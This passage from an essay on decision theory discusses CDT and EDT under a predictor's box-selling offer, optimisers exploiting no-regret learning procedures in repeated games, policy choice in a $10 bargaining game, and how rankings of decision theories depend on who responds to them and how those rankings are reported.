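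In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz rejects the assumption that a CDT follower should act on the probabilities he had before deliberating. Schwarz prefers a version of CDT in which an option has to look best at the moment of choice. As the buyer leans towards box 1, he becomes more confident that it is empty, and box 2 starts to look better, so he should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, he makes a profit on average and outperforms the EDT follower, who buys nothing. If she can foresee it, he has no stable choice. In that case, Schwarz finds buying nothing intuitively better than buying a box, though he could understand the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids any option.

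Another repair that Oesterheld and Conitzer consider is to have the CDT follower choose his whole plan on Monday. He would then keep his 20 cents, but he would still buy a box if the seller made the original offer without a Monday stage. They also consider letting the buyer hold several sets of probabilities at once and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. Under one set box 1 is probably empty, and under another box 2 is, so he buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that earns him $1,000 more under every set. The offer is therefore stronger evidence against the usual form of CDT than against two-boxing.

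A defender might accept the 20-cent loss on the grounds that CDT's advice often changes over time, but the seller's offer differs from Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT follower would pay to bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, then take both boxes afterwards because she can no longer influence the prediction. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, so the CDT follower's influence over it doesn't change between Monday and Tuesday.

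The offer might also seem strange, which may be a good reason to ignore it when asking what a rational choice is. Strangeness is a weaker reason to leave it out of a ranking, because sellers who could predict CDT followers would profit from making the offer common.

### Opponents who know how one learns

An opponent who plays the same person repeatedly can also exploit how she learns. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) study two players who repeat a game for many rounds. The learner uses a no-regret procedure, so she would not have earned noticeably more by playing any single action in every round. Her opponent, the optimiser, knows this and tries to earn as much as possible.

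His benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most he could earn per round by announcing a fixed mix of actions and letting her make her best reply. Under mild assumptions, he can get at least about this much from any no-regret learner. Whether he can get more depends on her procedure. In an example from Deng and colleagues, he chooses a row, she chooses a column, and his payoff comes first in each cell.

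| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, just above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If he plays Bottom more than half the time, her best reply is Mid and he gets −2. If he plays it half the time or less, he averages at most 0 whatever she plays.

Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and she nearly always picks the action with the best total so far, as several popular procedures do. He plays Top for the first 500 rounds. She settles on Left, and he gets 0 each round. He then switches to Bottom. The total for Left soon falls below zero, while the total for Mid starts at −500 and gets back to 0 only at the end. She therefore plays Right for nearly all of the second half, which gives him 2 each time and an average of about 1 a round over the whole game.

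Her regret is still close to zero, because no single action would have done noticeably better over the 1,000 rounds. But if she had played Mid whenever she played Right, she would have earned an extra 1 in each of those rounds. A "no-swap-regret" procedure guarantees she could not have gained much by consistently replacing one action with another. Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser can't beat the Stackelberg value against such a learner. He also can't beat it if she has only two actions, or if the players' payoffs always add up to the same total.

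Being hard to manipulate doesn't necessarily raise the learner's payoff. In the example, the learner averages about 0 whether the optimiser manipulates her or plays the fixed mix. A no-swap-regret learner would have done better against his switch from Top to Bottom, but he would have foreseen that and played differently. In some contract problems, both sides do better when the learner uses a procedure that the optimiser can manipulate.

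*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) therefore compares procedures by what the learner earns when her opponent knows her procedure and makes his best reply. One procedure dominates another if it earns her at least as much whatever the opponent's goals are, and noticeably more for some goals. In some games, other procedures dominate multiplicative weights, a widely used no-regret method. No procedure dominates a no-swap-regret procedure, but infinitely many other procedures are also undominated, and they differ in important ways.

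Their proofs treat each procedure as a menu of the long-run patterns of play that an opponent could bring about, from which he picks the one he likes best. In the example, the menu of a learner who follows the best total so far includes a pattern with Top and Left in half the rounds and Bottom and Right in the other half, but the menu of a no-swap-regret learner does not. All no-swap-regret procedures have the same menu, so they are equivalent from an optimising opponent's point of view, even when they work quite differently.

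Domination can't rank the procedures that remain after it has eliminated the dominated ones. Suppose procedure A earns 3 a round against a greedy opponent and 1 against a spiteful one, while procedure B earns 2 against each. Neither dominates the other. If more than half of opponents are greedy, A does better on average, but B is the better choice for someone who wants the highest guaranteed payoff.

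The same three researchers, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, extend this work in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) by giving the learner a probability for each set of goals her opponent might have. Every procedure then has an expected score, which makes a complete ranking possible again. The undominated procedures are exactly those that are best for some distribution of opponents. This explains why there are so many of them, and why the choice of distribution largely decides which procedure ranks first.

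Finding the winner may take a lot of computation. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give a fast method if the learner considers only no-regret procedures. Without that restriction, their method is fast only when the game is small or there are few kinds of opponent. If she instead wants the best guarantee against the worst kind of opponent, they show how to construct a procedure that achieves it without first working out how much it will earn.

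These results are about learning procedures, not CDT or FDT. But a learning procedure is a policy for a repeated game, so the same difficulty arises when two decision theories recommend different undominated policies. Even if we know that opponents will best respond, we can't tell which theory is better unless we also know what the opponents want.

*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) emphasizes that the results also depend on what the optimiser knows about the learner. The number of learners matters too. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a case with two no-regret learners in which the optimiser gets less than the Stackelberg value.

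An agent who knows how others learn can also benefit from facing several learners. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) imagine a marketplace where sellers use pricing programs and the owner knows how the programs learn. Even if every seller uses a no-swap-regret procedure, the owner may gain by changing his behaviour over time. Collina and colleagues construct procedures that prevent this if all the sellers use them together. These procedures have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, and no set of fast procedures can prevent such gains in all games unless Nash equilibria are much easier to compute than most computer scientists believe. A seller's protection therefore depends on which procedures the other sellers use, so we can't fully assess her procedure on its own.

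### Choosing a policy as a move in a game

The optimiser takes the learner's procedure as given and replies to it. In the $10 game from the discussion of commitments, both players may be trying to choose a policy that the other will reply to. The table compares three policies. A demander always asks for $9. A fair player asks for $5 and accepts a demand for $9 only 55% of the time, so demanding $9 from a fair player earns slightly less on average than asking for $5. An accepter takes whatever the other player leaves, and two accepters split the money equally. Each entry is the average payoff to the policy in that row.

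| | Against a demander | Against a fair player | Against an accepter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand $9 | $0 | $4.95 | $9 |
| Demand $5, refuse unfair demands 45% of the time | $0.55 | $5 | $5 |
| Accept anything | $1 | $5 | $5 |

No row is best against every column. Accepting anything is best against a demander, while demanding $9 is best against an accepter. Against a fair player, being fair and accepting anything both earn $5.

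Two fair players are in equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching to another row. A demander and an accepter are also in equilibrium. The accepter gets $1, but she would earn only 55 cents on average by playing fair and nothing by demanding $9. The players split the full $10 in both equilibria, so we can't use the total payoff to choose between them.

The approaches described earlier give different rankings for the same table. If we fix the opponents at a third of each type, demanders average $4.65, accepters $3.67 and fair players $3.52. If the opponent instead knows the policy and chooses his best reply from the table, demanders get $9, fair players get $5 and accepters get $1. Demanding $9 comes first both times, but two people who follow this advice with each other get nothing.

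Against a given opponent, fair play never earns more than accepting anything, because its advantage lies in deterring demands. This makes a population of fair players easy to disrupt. Fair players who become accepters lose nothing at first, but once accepters make up more than about 1.2% of the population, demanding $9 earns more than $5. If fair players accepted a $9 demand only 40% of the time instead of 55%, that threshold would rise to about 26%, but they would average 40 cents instead of 55 when they met a demander.

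A population can also get stuck with a worse mix. If 80% are demanders and 20% are accepters, both average $1.80. A fair player who joins them averages only $1.44, so people who copy whoever is doing best won't copy her. Everyone would get $5 if they all switched to playing fair at once. We can work out which populations can last by treating the choice of policy as a game, but to predict which one we will end up in, we also need to know the starting mix and how people change their policies.

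As with paying and refusing, we can't assign each row to one decision theory. A CDT follower who can commit first may become a demander, and a UDT follower could use any of the three policies, depending on her prior.

### Who gains from the tailoring

A tyrant could fine people for following any decision theory he disliked. The two-box seller, by contrast, makes an average of 25 cents each time a CDT follower buys a box. She can use the money to find more customers and improve her predictions, and her profit gives other people a reason to copy her. The extortionist and the driver in the desert also make money by tailoring their behaviour to the people they deal with, though the driver's tailoring benefits honest passengers too. Someone who only punishes a theory has to fund the punishment from other income. We should therefore expect to meet more people who profit from tailoring than people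 who merely punish.

Newcomb's predictor gives money away to everyone who plays. A CDT follower could accept that one-boxers do better and still keep his theory because he never expects to meet such a predictor. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that this defence is weaker against their offer, which gives sellers an incentive to seek out CDT followers.

The need to make a profit also limits how often people make such offers. Suppose it costs the seller 5 cents to approach somebody, and only CDT followers buy. She makes a profit if they make up more than a fifth of the people she approaches. If most of them give up CDT, or commit before her prediction to buying nothing, she will stop, and the few remaining CDT followers will be safe from her. A tyrant who doesn't care about money has no such reason to stop.

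This distinction differs from the one between fair and unfair problems. If a tyrant fined everybody who would one-box, whatever their reasons, the problem would be fair because he would be responding only to behaviour. It would also be purely punitive if he didn't keep the fines. Extortion is fair too, but extortionists can profit from it. Asking who has an incentive to create a problem is therefore a better way to predict which problems will arise than excluding unfair ones.

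Punishment can benefit the punisher indirectly. For example, refusing a demand for $9 can bring better offers. A government might fine followers of a theory to make its citizens easier to govern. Some people will also accept a loss to hurt others, as the indiscriminate extortionists in the region do. A ranking should include punishers if there is evidence that they exist or a plausible account of what they gain.

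### Reporting a ranking

A claim that one theory beats another is incomplete unless the responders are identified. A useful report would also describe what they want, how accurately they predict, and the population. It would include the values at which the order changes, so that someone in a different town could check whether the ranking applies there. The table gives this information for three of the comparisons above.

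| Ranking | Responders | Accuracy | Population | Where the order changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing beats paying | An extortionist who profits from payments and always carries out refused threats | 95% | Half the town pays | Paying leads if accuracy is below about 91% or if more than 90.5% of the town pays |
| Buying no box beats buying one | A seller who puts $3 in any box she predicts the buyer won't take | 75% | Enough buyers to make her offers profitable | Buying leads if accuracy is below two thirds |
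| Accepting a $9 demand five times in nine beats always accepting it | Opponents who demand as much as it pays them to, and some who always demand $9 | Adaptable opponents know the policy | Fewer than 90% always demand $9 | Always accepting leads above 90% |

The 95% in the table assumes that the prediction about a person would change if their policy did, so the report should also say whether this is true. It would not be true if the predictions were based only on people's addresses.

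Researchers will often have only rough estimates of these values. If they know only that the extortionist's accuracy is between 85% and 97%, they can't tell whether paying or refusing is better in an evenly divided town. At 85%, payers lose $85 a year and refusers lose $150, while at 97% payers lose $97 and refusers lose $30. Reporting both results would be more useful than averaging them, since a resident may know better than the researcher how well the extortionist can predict her.
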